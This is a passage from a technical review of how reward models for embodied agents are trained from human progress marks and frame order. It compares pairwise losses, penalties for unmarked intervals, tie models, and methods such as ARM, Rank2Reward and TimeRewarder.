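Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the reward. The overall scale mostly doesn't matter either. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a robot reward model with a similar pairwise loss, relies on the fact that multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. That holds only when the learned reward is the agent's sole objective. The Interactive Agents Team combined the learned reward with imitation at fixed weights, so a larger scale would give reinforcement learning more influence unless something else corrected for it. The ratio between gains and losses matters more, because changing it can change which policy is best.

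### Teaching the size of a step

Raters could grade their marks, for instance as minor or major. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to use such grades in reward models for language models. One is to subtract a margin from the gap, so that a major improvement needs a gap 3 larger than a negligible one to reach the same loss. Another is to multiply the loss by the grade. Neither method limits how large the gap can grow, but a soft label does. If the target probability for a pair is 0.75 instead of 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$ and rises if the gap widens further.

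Soft labels would need to depend on how many marks a pair spans. If two successive steps each have a target of 0.75, the utility gap should be about 1.1 for each step and 2.2 across both, which corresponds to a target of 0.90. Assigning 0.75 to every progress pair, however many marks it spans, would set targets that the utilities could not all meet.

Afsharrad and colleagues prefer to learn the thresholds between grades from the data. They prove that their losses also have no finite optimum when every example can be ordered correctly, so they penalize large thresholds to keep them from growing without limit. When their model made a mistake, it scored the wrong response higher by 0.5 on average and never by more than 2.5. For a standard Bradley-Terry model, the average was 3.8 and the largest errors were around 20. Some of this improvement may come from a smaller overall scale. But errors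 of 20 are a problem when an agent receives differences in $U$ as reward, because it would learn to seek them out.

There may be an easier way to weigh gains against losses. A rater who has just watched the solver pick up and drop the cup could compare the first moment with the last, which would order one of the pairs that the algorithm now discards. Most people could probably make this comparison in a few seconds, at least for a cup. The curves that Cabi and colleagues collected already order such pairs, because each curve places every moment of an episode on one scale.

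### Predicting the marks instead

Pairs leave the size of each step open. The Interactive Agents Team also tried a seemingly simpler method, in which the network predicts the marks and the agent receives a reward of 1 for progress and −1 for regress. They replaced the part of the network that outputs $U$ with one that estimates, at every step, the probability of a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark, given the marks so far. During reinforcement learning, the agent received a sample from these predictions as its reward. It did better than the agent trained by imitation alone, but significantly worse than the agent trained with pairs. The team describe these experiments as preliminary.

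Timing may explain much of the difference. Only about 1.2% of steps are marked (14 of 1,125 observations), so a network that always predicts "no mark" is nearly always right. A network trained to predict marks also has to learn exactly when a rater clicks. In the pairwise loss, a click that comes a second late still orders about 6,100 of its 6,400 pairs correctly. It mislabels the other 300 or so and misses a similar number that it should have ordered. Sampling also adds noise, because the agent may be rewarded on one attempt and not on an identical one.

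Labels for whole episodes don't show where in the episode the progress happened. Nie and colleagues trained a robot reward model to predict progress and compared two kinds of additional supervision. Robots trained on the model's rewards reached a mean evaluation score of 19.4% across four tasks when the added supervision was preferences between whole recordings, and 36.7% when it was labels for how progress changes between moments. The preference model was still good at picking the successful recording from a pair. These results support training on changes between moments if the agent needs a reward at every step, though they come from only four tasks.

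The preference model in this experiment took two recordings together as input, and its accuracy also depended on their order. It was 92.6% accurate when the successful recording came first and 99.3% when it came second. A utility network cannot have this order effect because it scores each moment separately and then subtracts one score from the other, so swapping the moments only reverses the sign of the result.

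### The network

The reward model receives the same images and dialogue as the solver. A ResNet, a stack of convolutional layers with shortcuts between them, turns each 96-by-72-pixel image into a 24-by-18 grid of vectors, one for each patch of the scene. The system splits the dialogue into word fragments from a vocabulary of 4,000 and converts each fragment into a vector. The agent in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* keeps the setter's latest sentence in its input until the setter speaks again, so the current request is available at every step.

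A transformer then combines the two sets of vectors. It updates each vector using information from the others, so that the word "duck" can be matched to the patch that contains the duck. The reward model has eight transformer layers, up from four in the earlier agent. The transformer's output goes to an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a memory from one observation to the next. In the reward model, a small final network turns the LSTM's output into a single number, $U$.

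The memory lets $U$ depend on the whole episode so far and makes training on pairs computationally practical. One run through an episode gives a utility at every moment, and comparing all the pairs then takes little more than subtraction.

Fine visual detail seems to matter, since the earlier agent performed worse when the team reduced the grid from 432 vectors to 30. That experiment tested the agent's behaviour, but a reward model that has to tell a duck on the shelf from one beside the shelf presumably needs at least as much detail.

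### Starting from a cloned agent

The team initialised the reward model with the parameters of an agent trained by behavioural cloning and added the part that outputs $U$. The network already has some ability to recognise objects, follow instructions and keep track of an episode when training starts, so it doesn't have to learn these skills from the marks alone.

However, the reward model may share the agent's blind spots because it starts with the same parameters. The earlier cloned agent was good at going to places and lifting things, but worse at counting and at positioning objects relative to each other. If the agent miscounts because it can't distinguish the objects on a crowded shelf, the reward model may have trouble noticing the mistake. Training on five million marks should correct some of this, especially mistakes that raters see often.

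During training, the team added two further losses to the ordering loss, all with equal weight. The first is behavioural cloning itself. The reward model keeps the parts of the network that choose actions and continues to learn to predict what people did in recordings of two human players:

$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \ln \pi(a_{n,t} \mid o_{n,\le t})$$

where $B$ is the number of recordings in the batch, $a_{n,t}$ is the person's action at step $t$ of recording $n$, and $o_{n,\le t}$ is everything the player had observed by then. Nobody uses these predicted actions when the network serves as a reward model. Their purpose is to shape the layers underneath, since predicting a person's next move requires some grasp of what that person is trying to do.

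The other loss trains the network to tell whether an image and a piece of dialogue come from the same episode. Half the examples are genuine, and the others combine an image from one episode with dialogue from another. A small extra network estimates the probability $D$ that the two belong together, and the loss is $-\ln D$ for a genuine example and $-\ln(1 - D)$ for a mismatched one. In the earlier agent, this loss slowed training by less than 1%, and removing it made the agent worse. The team found that both losses also improved the reward model but did not report by how much.

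### Artificial mistakes

Real recordings contain few mistakes because people playing the solver don't make many, so the team created additional negative examples. For each episode, with a probability of 0.33, they either replaced the setter's instruction with another from the same batch or replaced what the solver said with another utterance.

Swapping the instruction makes competent behaviour wrong for the task. If the solver carries a duck to the bedroom shelf but the instruction is now about the colour of a ball, the same movements no longer count as progress. A network that had learned to reward any confident handling of objects would get these examples wrong, so it has to check behaviour against the instruction. The natural way to label such an episode is to change its progress marks to regress marks, although the team describe only the swap.

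Swapped utterances are probably noisier. In the recordings used for the earlier agent, the solver's utterances averaged two words, and at least a quarter were a single word. Replacing a correct "yes" with a "yes" from another episode leaves the answer correct, but the network would learn to treat it as a mistake. This shouldn't happen often enough to spoil the training, though it may weaken the reward for short answers.

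Both kinds of swap mostly produce obvious errors. Liang and colleagues observe that swapped instructions teach a model which task a recording belongs to, whereas an object in the wrong place is a failure under the right instruction. A random swap seldom turns "put the duck on the shelf" into "put the duck on the chair". To learn near misses like this, the network depends on real examples marked by raters, so recordings of the agent's own failures are especially valuable.

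The first few seconds of an episode may also fit many instructions equally well, because the solver may just be crossing a room. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) accounts for this when it trains a robot's progress model with instructions from other tasks. Its loss favours a higher score under the correct instruction than under the wrong one, and the weight of this comparison grows as the demonstration advances. Early on, when the robot's movements could belong to either task, the loss penalises the model only slightly for scoring both instructions alike.

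## Treating intervals in which nothing was marked

Most of an episode passes without a mark. The solver crosses a room, waits for the setter to speak, or carries a cup past a sofa, and the rater has no reason to click. The ordering loss can't use two moments from the same unmarked stretch, because nobody has said which is better. The algorithm in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses them anyway. For each such pair it applies the penalty

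$$L = C\,(U_2 - U_1)^2$$

where $C$ is a positive constant that sets how much unmarked pairs count compared with ordered ones. The penalty is zero when the two utilities are equal and grows with the square of the gap, whichever moment is higher.

### A flat line between events

In the cup example, the partly trained network gave the five moments the utilities $(0,\ 0.2,\ 1.2,\ 1.0,\ 0.5)$. Two pairs of moments have no mark between them. $U$ rose by 0.2 between moments 0 and 1, while the solver walked to the table, and fell by 0.2 between moments 2 and 3, while it carried the cup. Each pair adds $0.2^2 \times C = 0.04C$ to the penalty. The slope of the penalty is $2C$ times the gap, so with $C = 1$ it pushes the two utilities in each pair together with strength 0.4.

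The penalty is especially hard on slow drift. Added up over all the pairs in an unmarked stretch of $n$ moments, it comes to

$$C\sum_{i<j}(U_i - U_j)^2 = C\,n\sum_{i}(U_i - \bar U)^2$$

where $\bar U$ is the average utility of the stretch, so it pulls every moment towards that average. Suppose $U$ creeps up by 0.01 per observation over 80 observations. If the loss compared only neighbouring observations, the whole stretch would cost $0.008C$. Comparing all the pairs costs $341C$, because moments far apart in the stretch differ by much more than 0.01.

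Without the penalty, a network could easily learn to drift. If all 14 marks in an episode are positive, a network that raises $U$ as time passes gets every ordered pair right. Evenly spaced marks would divide the 1,125 observations into 15 stretches of 75, giving 41,625 pairs with no mark between them, or about 7% of all pairs. Those pairs are the only evidence in the episode that elapsed time isn't progress.

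The penalty also matters when the setter moves on to a new request. The completed share of the current task then drops from 100% to zero, even though the solver has done nothing wrong. Raters have nothing to mark at that moment, so the penalty trains the network to keep $U$ level.

The penalty does not determine how large the jumps at the marks should be. The utilities $(0, 0, 3, 3, 2)$ and $(0, 0, 3, 3, -6)$ assign different losses to dropping the cup, but both are flat wherever the rater marked nothing, so both have a penalty of zero.

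### Unmarked pairs as ties

A more conventional choice would be to treat an unmarked pair as a tie and train the network to predict a probability of one half that the later moment is better. With $d = U_2 - U_1$, the cross-entropy loss for that target is

$$-\tfrac12 \ln\sigma(d) - \tfrac12 \ln\sigma(-d) = \tfrac12\ln\big[(1+e^{-d})(1+e^{d})\big] = \ln\!\big(2\cosh(d/2)\big)$$

For small gaps, this loss is about $\ln 2 + d^2/8$. The constant $\ln 2$ has no effect on training, so near zero a tie label acts like the squared penalty with $C = 1/8$. For large gaps, the loss grows only linearly, as about $|d|/2$.

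| Gap $d$ | Tie label, loss above $\ln 2$ | Squared penalty, $C = 1/8$ | Pull from tie label | Pull from squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.125 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.13 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 4.31 | 12.5 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

The squared penalty and the tie label differ most when an unmarked pair spans a real event. The gradient from an ordered pair never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so at a gap of 10, one such mistake under the squared penalty outweighs two ordered pairs, however badly the network misorders them. The gradient from a tie label never exceeds 0.5.

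*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists standard treatments of ties, including giving each side half a win, giving both sides a full win, and dropping the tie. Cabi and colleagues effectively dropped ties by ignoring pairs of frames with similar sketched values.

Statisticians have also extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) explains that Rao and Kupper did so in 1967 by assuming that a judge can't detect a difference below some threshold $\alpha$. The later moment wins with probability $\sigma(d - \alpha)$, the earlier one wins with probability $\sigma(-d - \alpha)$, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Davidson's 1970 model instead makes the probabilities of these three outcomes proportional to $e^{d/2}$, $e^{-d/2}$ and $2\nu$,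 where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Unlike Rao and Kupper's model, it keeps the Bradley-Terry odds of the later moment winning rather than the earlier one.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, chose $\alpha = \ln 3$ for Rao-Kupper and $\nu = 1$ for Davidson, so that evenly matched options tie half the time. When the score difference is near zero, the loss for a tied pair then behaves like the squared penalty, with $C = 3/16$ for Rao-Kupper and $C = 1/16$ for Davidson.

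Chen and colleagues tested both models by training language models to translate. Half of the training pairs had a clear winner, and the other half had two translations of nearly equal quality. When they trained only on the clear pairs, the language model's scores for new clear pairs differed by 8.2 on average. But its scores for near-equal pairs also differed widely, with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it strongly preferred one of two translations that were about equally good. Training on both kinds of pair with Rao-Kupper reduced that standard deviation to 1.3 and the average difference on clear pairs to 2.9. Translation quality stayed about the same, whereas it fell when they added the near-equal pairs and labelled the slightly better translation as a clear winner.

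A progress model without a neutral term could plausibly make the same mistake and assign quite different utilities to two moments in an uneventful walk. But an explicit tie model may not be worth the trouble. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* reports that Davidson's model did significantly worse than simpler treatments of ties in its comparison of algorithms, a result it calls unexpected.

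### How large should the weight be?

The Interactive Agents Team's list of hyperparameters doesn't include $C$, so anyone who reproduces the method has to choose it. If $C$ is too small, $U$ can drift between marks. The agent receives the change in $U$ as reward, so a drift of 0.01 per observation over 75 observations gives it 0.75 for no work, a quarter of the reward for an event worth 3.

If $C$ is too large, the penalty shrinks the jumps that the network should learn. This happens because raters click late. Take the earlier case of a progress mark with 80 observations on each side and a click that comes about a second, or four observations, late. Suppose that the network places a single jump of size $g$ at the event itself and keeps $U$ flat everywhere else. Then 6,080 ordered pairs span the jump, and so do 304 pairs with no mark between them. The part of the loss that depends on $g$ is

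$$6080\,\ln(1 + e^{-g}) + 304\,C g^2$$

| $C$ | Jump with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.2 |
| 0.125 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.4 |

Replacing the squared penalty with a tie label would give a jump of 3.7. If every click were perfectly timed, no unmarked pair would span the event, and the loss would keep falling as $g$ grew. Late clicks therefore limit the jumps where the ordering loss does not, though not for a good reason. The limit is tighter for events that are hard to time, such as arriving near a sofa, than for events that happen at an obvious moment, such as picking up a cup.

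A large $C$ also suppresses reward for gradual progress. A solver that carries a duck across the house gets closer to the bedroom with every step, but the rater may click only when the solver enters. The penalty then trains the network to give all the reward at the door and none on the way. With the team's discount factor of 0.96, a reward 80 steps away keeps only 4% of its value. A smaller $C$ would allow some reward along the way if the network learned from other recordings that approaching the right room tends to precede a progress mark.

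A developer could choose $C$ using recordings that several people have checked closely. In stretches where they agree that nothing happened, the changes in $U$ should be small compared with the jumps at clear events. If a higher $C$ shrinks both by the same factor, it has mostly changed the overall scale of $U$.

### No mark doesn't always mean no change

The penalty treats a missing mark as a judgment that the two moments are equally good, but raters never made that judgment. The Interactive Agents Team asked them to mark conspicuous progress and mistakes, so an unmarked stretch may contain less obvious changes.

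Some of these false neutrals come from raters who miss an event. Most episodes had one rater, so there was usually nobody to catch the omission. If we consider only the pair of moments just before and just after some recurring event, with $C = 1/8$, the gap with the lowest loss is about 3.1 when raters overlook the event 5% of the time and about 1.0 when they overlook it half the time. The agent therefore gets less reward for an event that is easy to miss, even though everyone who noticed it called it progress.

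Other changes happen out of the raters' view. Raters watch from the solver's viewpoint, so if the duck slides off the shelf after the solver turns away, they have nothing to mark. The network receives no information about the fall either, so the best it can do is keep $U$ flat until the solver looks back.

Unmarked intervals should cause fewer problems for dialogue than for movement. The written criteria require a mark on every utterance by the solver, so an unmarked interval usually means that the solver said nothing. For movement, raters decide for themselves what to mark.

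A similar problem arises when language models compare texts and name the qualities on which they differ. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, point out that statisticians developed tie models for ties that assert near-equality, whereas a judge may leave out a quality only because it didn't stand out. They make a mention more likely the larger the difference:

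$$P(\text{mention}) = \sigma\big(\ln(2\cosh d) + \gamma\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is not the discount factor but a number that reflects how readily the judge mentions that quality at all.

The same formula could apply to marks, with a loss of $-\ln(1 - P(\text{mention}))$ for an unmarked pair. If $\gamma = -3$, a gap of 0.5 adds only about 0.01 to the loss, while a gap of 6 adds about 3. $U$ could then rise a little during a walk with almost no penalty, but a large jump that a rater would probably have noticed would increase the loss much more. The squared penalty with $C = 1/8$ adds 0.03 and 4.5 for the same gaps.

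A missing mention may be only weak evidence that a difference is small. Arnaudo and colleagues tested a version of their model on four language models' comparisons of student essays. Taking the estimated differences into account reduced the squared error in predicting mentions by 3% to 23%, compared with using only each quality's usual rate of mention. The size of a difference affected whether a judge mentioned it, but the judge's habits in what to mention explained much more. Human raters of video may behave differently, but this result is a reason not to set $C$ very high.

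Having raters confirm when nothing changed would be safer. Nie and colleagues annotate stalls as events, including a 26-second stall in which a robot kept trying to grasp a fork that stayed on the table. A developer could apply the neutral penalty only to confirmed stretches and ignore the other unmarked pairs. That would remove most false neutrals, but raters would have to provide more labels, and the network would get less protection against drift.

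Forcing a model to answer +1 or −1 is the opposite mistake, because both answers are wrong when progress stalls. Liang and colleagues include a baseline that requires this choice for two neighbouring observations, even though the same prompt allows for unchanged progress.

### Predicting the rater's clicks

A classifier can include "nothing happened" as one of its possible outputs instead of expressing it as a small gap in utility. The Interactive Agents Team's alternative reward model, which predicts the marks themselves, takes this approach. It trains on the negative log-probability of what the rater did:

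$$L_t = -\ln P(y_t \mid \text{episode so far},\ \text{earlier marks})$$

Labeling these intervals "no mark" avoids false neutrals in one sense, because the label is correct whenever the rater didn't click, whatever happened to the cup. But the model then learns to predict when people click, while the agent needs a signal of when the task has moved forward.

The model's input also differs between training and use. During training, it receives the rater's label from the previous step, but when it rewards an agent, it receives its own previous output. Because those outputs are random draws, one unlucky draw can affect later predictions as well as the current reward. Using the probability of a positive mark minus the probability of a negative mark as the reward would remove the noise from the reward itself, but the model would still need some history of marks as input.

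The two reward models had the same auxiliary losses, starting parameters and artificial mistakes, so those can't explain why the agent trained on predicted marks did worse than the one trained with pairs. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of classification from the effects of random sampling or exact timing.

### Labelling every interval

*ARM* avoids the timing problem by asking people about intervals. An annotator compares two observations from a recording and labels the change between them +1 if the robot advanced, −1 if it moved away from the goal or made an error, and 0 if it made no substantial progress, for example because it was waiting. Every interval labelled 0 has therefore been looked at by a person. In the cup task, the annotator would have to decide whether carrying the cup towards the shelf counts as progress, whereas a Playhouse rater could leave it unmarked.

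The reward model takes five frames spaced one second apart, the robot's joint positions, and the written instruction. CLIP, a pretrained network, turns the images and text into vectors, and an eight-layer transformer combines them using only current and past inputs. One output, the interval head, classifies the change between consecutive frames and is trained with ordinary cross-entropy. A second, the completion head, estimates the probability that the task is finished. Frames that show a finished task are rare in long recordings, so the completion head uses focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently.

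*ARM* builds a progress curve by setting progress to 1 where the completion head detects success and adding up the predicted labels to fill in the earlier frames. In an example with a robot folding a towel, the curve falls from 86.15% at 69 seconds to 84.62% at 70 seconds, when the model predicts −1. These values are 56/65 and 55/65, so each label seems to move the curve by 1/65 of the task.

This gives the curve a definite scale, which pairwise ranking doesn't, but the scale mostly measures time. If a towel comes undone in one second and takes 20 seconds to fold again, the curve falls by one step and then rises by 20, counting the same folds twice. The fall at 70 seconds also shows the problem of necessary steps back, because the robot was adjusting the towel's edge to prepare for the final fold.

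Classification errors also add up along the curve. If the model gets one label in 20 wrong by one step, and the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, a 74-second recording would accumulate an error of about two steps, which is only 3% of the task in the towel example. A model that regularly mistakes waiting for progress would accumulate a larger error, because those mistakes would all be in the same direction.

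In a study with five annotators, *ARM* found that one person could label 250 samples in an eight-hour shift with the three labels, compared with 100 when marking the boundaries between subtasks. If a sample is one recording, and recordings last 74 seconds on average, the three labels take about 1.6 minutes of work per minute of video and the boundaries take 3.9. Cao and colleagues measured only 1.1 minutes for boundaries, so the saving probably depends a lot on the task and the interface. *ARM* also claims high consistency between annotators but gives no figure.

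Once trained, the model can label more than 400,000 samples in eight hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 3,000 for a general vision-language model. That is more than 133 times as many as the vision-language model and 1,600 times as many as a person using the three labels, although *ARM* gives the 133 figure as the speedup over people. The speed is useful only if the labels are right, because the model then trains on many of its own labels.

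On 50 test recordings, the reconstructed curves had a mean squared error of 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a typical error of about 4 percentage points. SARM, an earlier model based on subtasks, had a mean squared error of 0.0059, or about 8 percentage points. The paper doesn't explain how the true curves were obtained. If they came from the same three-way labels, the comparison would favour the model trained on such labels. The completion head correctly classified all 12 successful recordings and all 12 failures, while SARM classified 10 of the successes and 11 of the failures correctly. A head that recognised only 80% of successes would still get all 12 right about 7% of the time.

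*ARM* then used the curves to weight demonstrations, and the resulting robot folded towels with a 99.4% success rate. This is good evidence that the labels work for a single task with a fixed sequence of steps. The Playhouse has no such sequence, and labelling every second of its 30,000 hours of recordings would take more than 100 million labels, whereas the Interactive Agents Team collected five million marks.

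## Using frame order as the label, alone or with marked events

When a person or a robot completes a task without trouble, the later of two frames nearly always shows the task closer to completion, so labelling every second by hand adds little. A developer can instead use the order of the frames as the label, without annotators. This also doesn't require a record of the demonstrator's actions, so ordinary footage of people doing the task is usable in principle.

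In terms of the Playhouse algorithm, a frame-order label acts as if a rater had put a progress mark between every two moments of the episode, so no pair counts as regress or neutral.

### Ranking the frames of a demonstration

In *Rank2Reward*, Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024) train a utility network on pairs of frames sampled from the same demonstration. They use the same Bradley-Terry loss as the Playhouse algorithm, always with the later frame as the winner. They assume that the demonstrations are optimal and that progress never decreases during them.

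Although the labels give only an order, training on them tends to make $U$ track elapsed time. If an optimiser could freely set the utilities of five successive frames, the largest-margin solution would be proportional to $(-2, -1, 0, 1, 2)$. Every step would be the same size, so a second spent looking for the cup would raise $U$ as much as the second in which the solver picks it up. A real network can't track time this closely, because similar frames appear early in one demonstration and late in another.

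The network also has no experience of anything the demonstrators didn't do. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent trained on its scores will find unfamiliar states that the network happens to overrate. They therefore train a discriminator, a second network that estimates the probability $D$ that a frame comes from a demonstration and not from the agent. With $U$ set to 0 at the start of the demonstration, $\sigma(U)$ is the probability that a frame shows progress since then, and the agent maximises

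$$\log \sigma(U) + \alpha \log \frac{D}{1-D}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the discriminator. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the agent reaches a state that looks nearly finished, with $\sigma(U) = 0.95$, but that no demonstrator ever visited, with $D = 0.02$. Its score is −3.94. A frame from early in the task, with $\sigma(U) = 0.6$ and $D = 0.5$, scores −0.51. This makes strange states unattractive, but it also penalises a perfectly good method that no demonstrator used.

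*Learning About Progress from Experts* (Bruce, Anand and colleagues, 2023) uses frame order for much longer tasks. The researchers learn a function that only rises over the course of expert play in NetHack, a dungeon game, and use it to guide exploration where rewards are sparse. They report that their method explores much more efficiently than earlier ones.

Their introductory example is cleaning a shelf, which means taking everything off, cleaning it and putting everything back. A rater who judges each moment by how the shelf looks might well mark the first step as regress. Frame order labels it as progress, because the step comes before the end of a successful demonstration. Frame order also labels taking down the old tower before building the right one as progress, so it is a better label there than the Playhouse marks.

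### Predicting the distance between two frames

Order alone doesn't distinguish a pair of neighbouring frames from a pair at opposite ends of the video. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network to predict how far apart two frames are. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames, the target is

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

In a video of 101 frames, the distance from frame 20 to frame 50 is 0.3, and from frame 50 back to frame 20 it is −0.3. The network trains on pairs in both orders.

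Liu and colleagues justify this target with a simple model. If every step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches its goal, and the demonstrator takes the best possible route, then the number of frames left equals the remaining penalty. This makes time the right measure of progress, but the argument depends on the demonstrator wasting no time.

During reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is the predicted distance from the current frame to the next, so the agent depends on predictions for neighbouring frames. If the developer chose training pairs uniformly from a 101-frame video, only 2% would be neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead choose a gap of $\Delta$ frames with probability proportional to $1/\Delta$. About 19% of pairs are then neighbours and 56% are at most ten frames apart, while 13% are still more than 50 frames apart.

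The network predicts the distance as a probability distribution over 20 bins between −1 and 1. Training uses cross-entropy against a target that splits its weight between the two bins nearest the true distance. If each bin's value is its centre, a step of 0.01 falls between the bins at −0.05 and 0.05, so the target gives 60% to the upper bin and 40% to the lower one. A backward step of the same size reverses these shares. The reward for a single step therefore comes from a fairly small shift in probability.

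Because the network predicts a reward for each pair separately, its rewards don't have to cancel when the agent returns to where it started. If it predicts 0.012 for picking up the cup and −0.010 for putting it back, the agent gains 0.002 each time it does both. Training on both orders of each pair makes this error smaller but doesn't rule it out. If a model instead scores each moment and uses the difference as the reward, the rewards always cancel, apart from the effect of discounting.

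Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on ten tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or dropping a ball into a basket. Each task came with 100 videos of a scripted controller. The agents received the learned reward plus a success bonus of ten times the largest learned reward in roughly the first 100 episodes. After 200,000 steps, they succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten tasks. TimeRewarder also beat Meta-World's handwritten dense reward on nine tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to handwritten rewards giving little feedback before the arm touches anything.

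These results are strong, but scripted controllers suit the method unusually well because they move straight to the goal without pausing. The success bonus also helped.

Removing or replacing parts of the method hurt performance on different tasks. Without reversed pairs, the network could only predict distances from 0 to 1, and performance fell sharply on the basketball task and on pushing a kettle with a stick. Failed grasps are common in both tasks, and the network scored them as partial progress. Uniform sampling hurt performance on tasks that need precise contact. Predicting the distance as a single number hurt performance on tasks with a long preparation and a short decisive action, such as lifting a ring off a peg.

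Another variant predicted each frame's position in the video and used the change in predicted position as reward, which is closest to how the Playhouse model uses $U$. It did worse than comparing pairs, but it also sampled frames uniformly, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pairing.

Liu and colleagues also tried 20 videos of people doing similar tasks in the real world. On three tasks, neither these videos nor a single simulator video was enough to train a good reward model, but using both led to much higher success rates. Presumably the human videos supplied variety, and the simulator video connected that variety to what the agent would see.

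### The dropped cup under frame order

The earlier cup recording ends with the cup on the floor. Frame order gives all ten pairs of moments the same label, whatever the rater marked.

| Pairs of moments | Label from the marks | Label from frame order |
|---|---|---|
| (0,2), (0,3), (1,2), (1,3) | Progress | Progress |
| (2,4), (3,4) | Regress | Progress |
| (0,1), (2,3) | No change | Progress |
| (0,4), (1,4) | None | Progress |

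If the moments are evenly spaced, their normalised times are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The last moment, with the cup on the floor, therefore gets a score of 1, the same as a finished task.

A developer can avoid this example by leaving out failed recordings, but a successful recording may contain the same mistake. Suppose the solver drops the cup after 20 seconds, picks it up again after 30, and puts it on the shelf after 40. The time label rises from 0.5 at the drop to 0.75 at the second pick-up, although the solver spends those ten seconds getting back to where it was before the drop. The label would rise by the same amount if the solver stood still for ten seconds.

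Setbacks like this are rare in some collections and common in others. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, collected 1,953 expert demonstrations of a robot handling parcels and found only 18 intervals with an error. Most of the robot recordings that Nie and colleagues kept for Event2Reward show policies rather than experts, and 30% of the successful recordings contained a stall or a setback. Frame order is therefore a reasonable label for careful demonstrations. The larger problem is that careful demonstrations contain few mistakes, so they give a network little training on the situations an inexperienced agent gets into.

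A model trained on frame order may still give sensible scores in some of these cases. If a cup falls back onto the table, the scene looks much like the beginning of other demonstrations, so a network that sees only the current image could lower its score. A network with a memory could instead learn to count frames, which predicts the time label very well regardless of what happens to the cup. Liang and colleagues explain that ReWiND, a robot reward model from 2025, is designed to prevent this by giving only the first frame a code for its position in the video.

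A network that sees only single frames has no memory, so it can't distinguish moments that look the same. Liu and colleagues describe a robot that puts an object in a drawer and passes through the same visible position twice, four steps before the goal and again one step before it. The network predicts the average for both, 2.5 steps. They suggest that adding earlier frames to the input would fix this, and concede that tasks with a lot of back-and-forth movement are a weak point.

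Wang and colleagues give their network a memory and have it predict a distribution over progress. If the distribution has two peaks because the image fits two stages of the task, they choose the peak closest to the previous estimate. This avoids averaging the peaks into an estimate that fits neither stage, although an early wrong choice could presumably persist for a while.

### Reversed and repeated frames

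A developer can also create examples of setbacks from successful videos. ReWiND plays part of a demonstration backwards and trains the network to lower its score as that part plays. World Value Models, a 2026 method, leaves some chunks of a video unchanged, repeats frames in others, and reverses others, so the labels rise, stay level or fall. These labels require nothing beyond the original video, and elapsed time no longer predicts them perfectly.

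A reversed pick-up doesn't look much like a dropped cup, though. In the reversed video, the hand lowers the cup to the table, sets it upright, lets go and moves away. When a robot drops a cup, the cup speeds up as it falls from a height and may roll away, while the hand usually stays where it was. Liang and colleagues point out that training on rewound videos teaches a network to score backward playback lower, but a real drop happens forwards.

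The network might therefore learn to spot video that runs backwards. Physically impossible scenes, such as spilled water rising into a glass, would be especially easy to recognise. Repeated frames have a similar weakness because they show no motion, whereas a robot that has stopped making progress often keeps moving, for example by reaching for the same fork again and again.

Nie and colleagues add that rearranging a demonstration can't produce a state that wasn't in it. If nobody dropped the cup on the floor, reversing the demonstration won't show the network a cup on the floor. TimeRewarder's reversed pairs have this limitation too. Each pair is two still images, so it can't teach the network to recognise backward motion, but both images still come from a successful demonstration.

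Wang and colleagues use real errors instead. Annotators divide each recording into stages and mark the frames in which something goes wrong. Each stage covers a fixed share of the progress scale, and the target normally rises steadily across that share. During an error the target falls, usually as fast as it had been rising. Afterwards it rises fast enough to reach the top of the share by the end of the stage.

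For example, suppose a stage runs from 0.25 to 0.50 and lasts 100 frames, and the annotator marks frames 40 to 60 as an error. The target reaches 0.35 at frame 40, falls to 0.30 by frame 60, and then climbs twice as fast as before to reach 0.50. The network is therefore trained on a falling target during the mistake. But the size of the fall depends on how long the error lasts, so smashing a cup in five frames lowers the target less than a clumsy grasp that takes twenty.

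### Preferences between recordings and signed changes

Robometer, published in 2026, keeps normalised time as the label for expert demonstrations and adds comparisons between whole recordings. Its shared vision-language model has three outputs: progress at each frame, success, and which of two recordings is better. A failed attempt can't provide a valid time label, but it can still serve as the worse recording in a comparison. Liang and colleagues report that the training collection of more than a million recordings includes failed and suboptimal ones. In the cup task, a comparison can teach the network that an attempt ending with the cup on the shelf is better than one ending with it on the floor. The failed attempt may have been just as good until the last second, but the comparison doesn't mark when it went wrong, so the network has to infer that.

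Robo-Dopamine, from 2025, predicts a signed change in progress between two states. Its network takes the start and goal of a task, plus a before state and an after state, and outputs a "hop" between −1 and 1. A positive hop is a share of the remaining distance, and a negative hop is a share of the progress already made. From progress of 0.6, a hop of 0.5 leads to 0.8, because it covers half of the remaining 0.4. A hop of −0.5 from there leads to 0.4, so equal hops in opposite directions don't cancel. Returning from 0.8 to 0.6 takes a hop of −0.25. Chained hops always keep progress between 0 and 1. The labels come from annotated stages as well as time, so the network can learn from real losses of progress if annotators have marked them.

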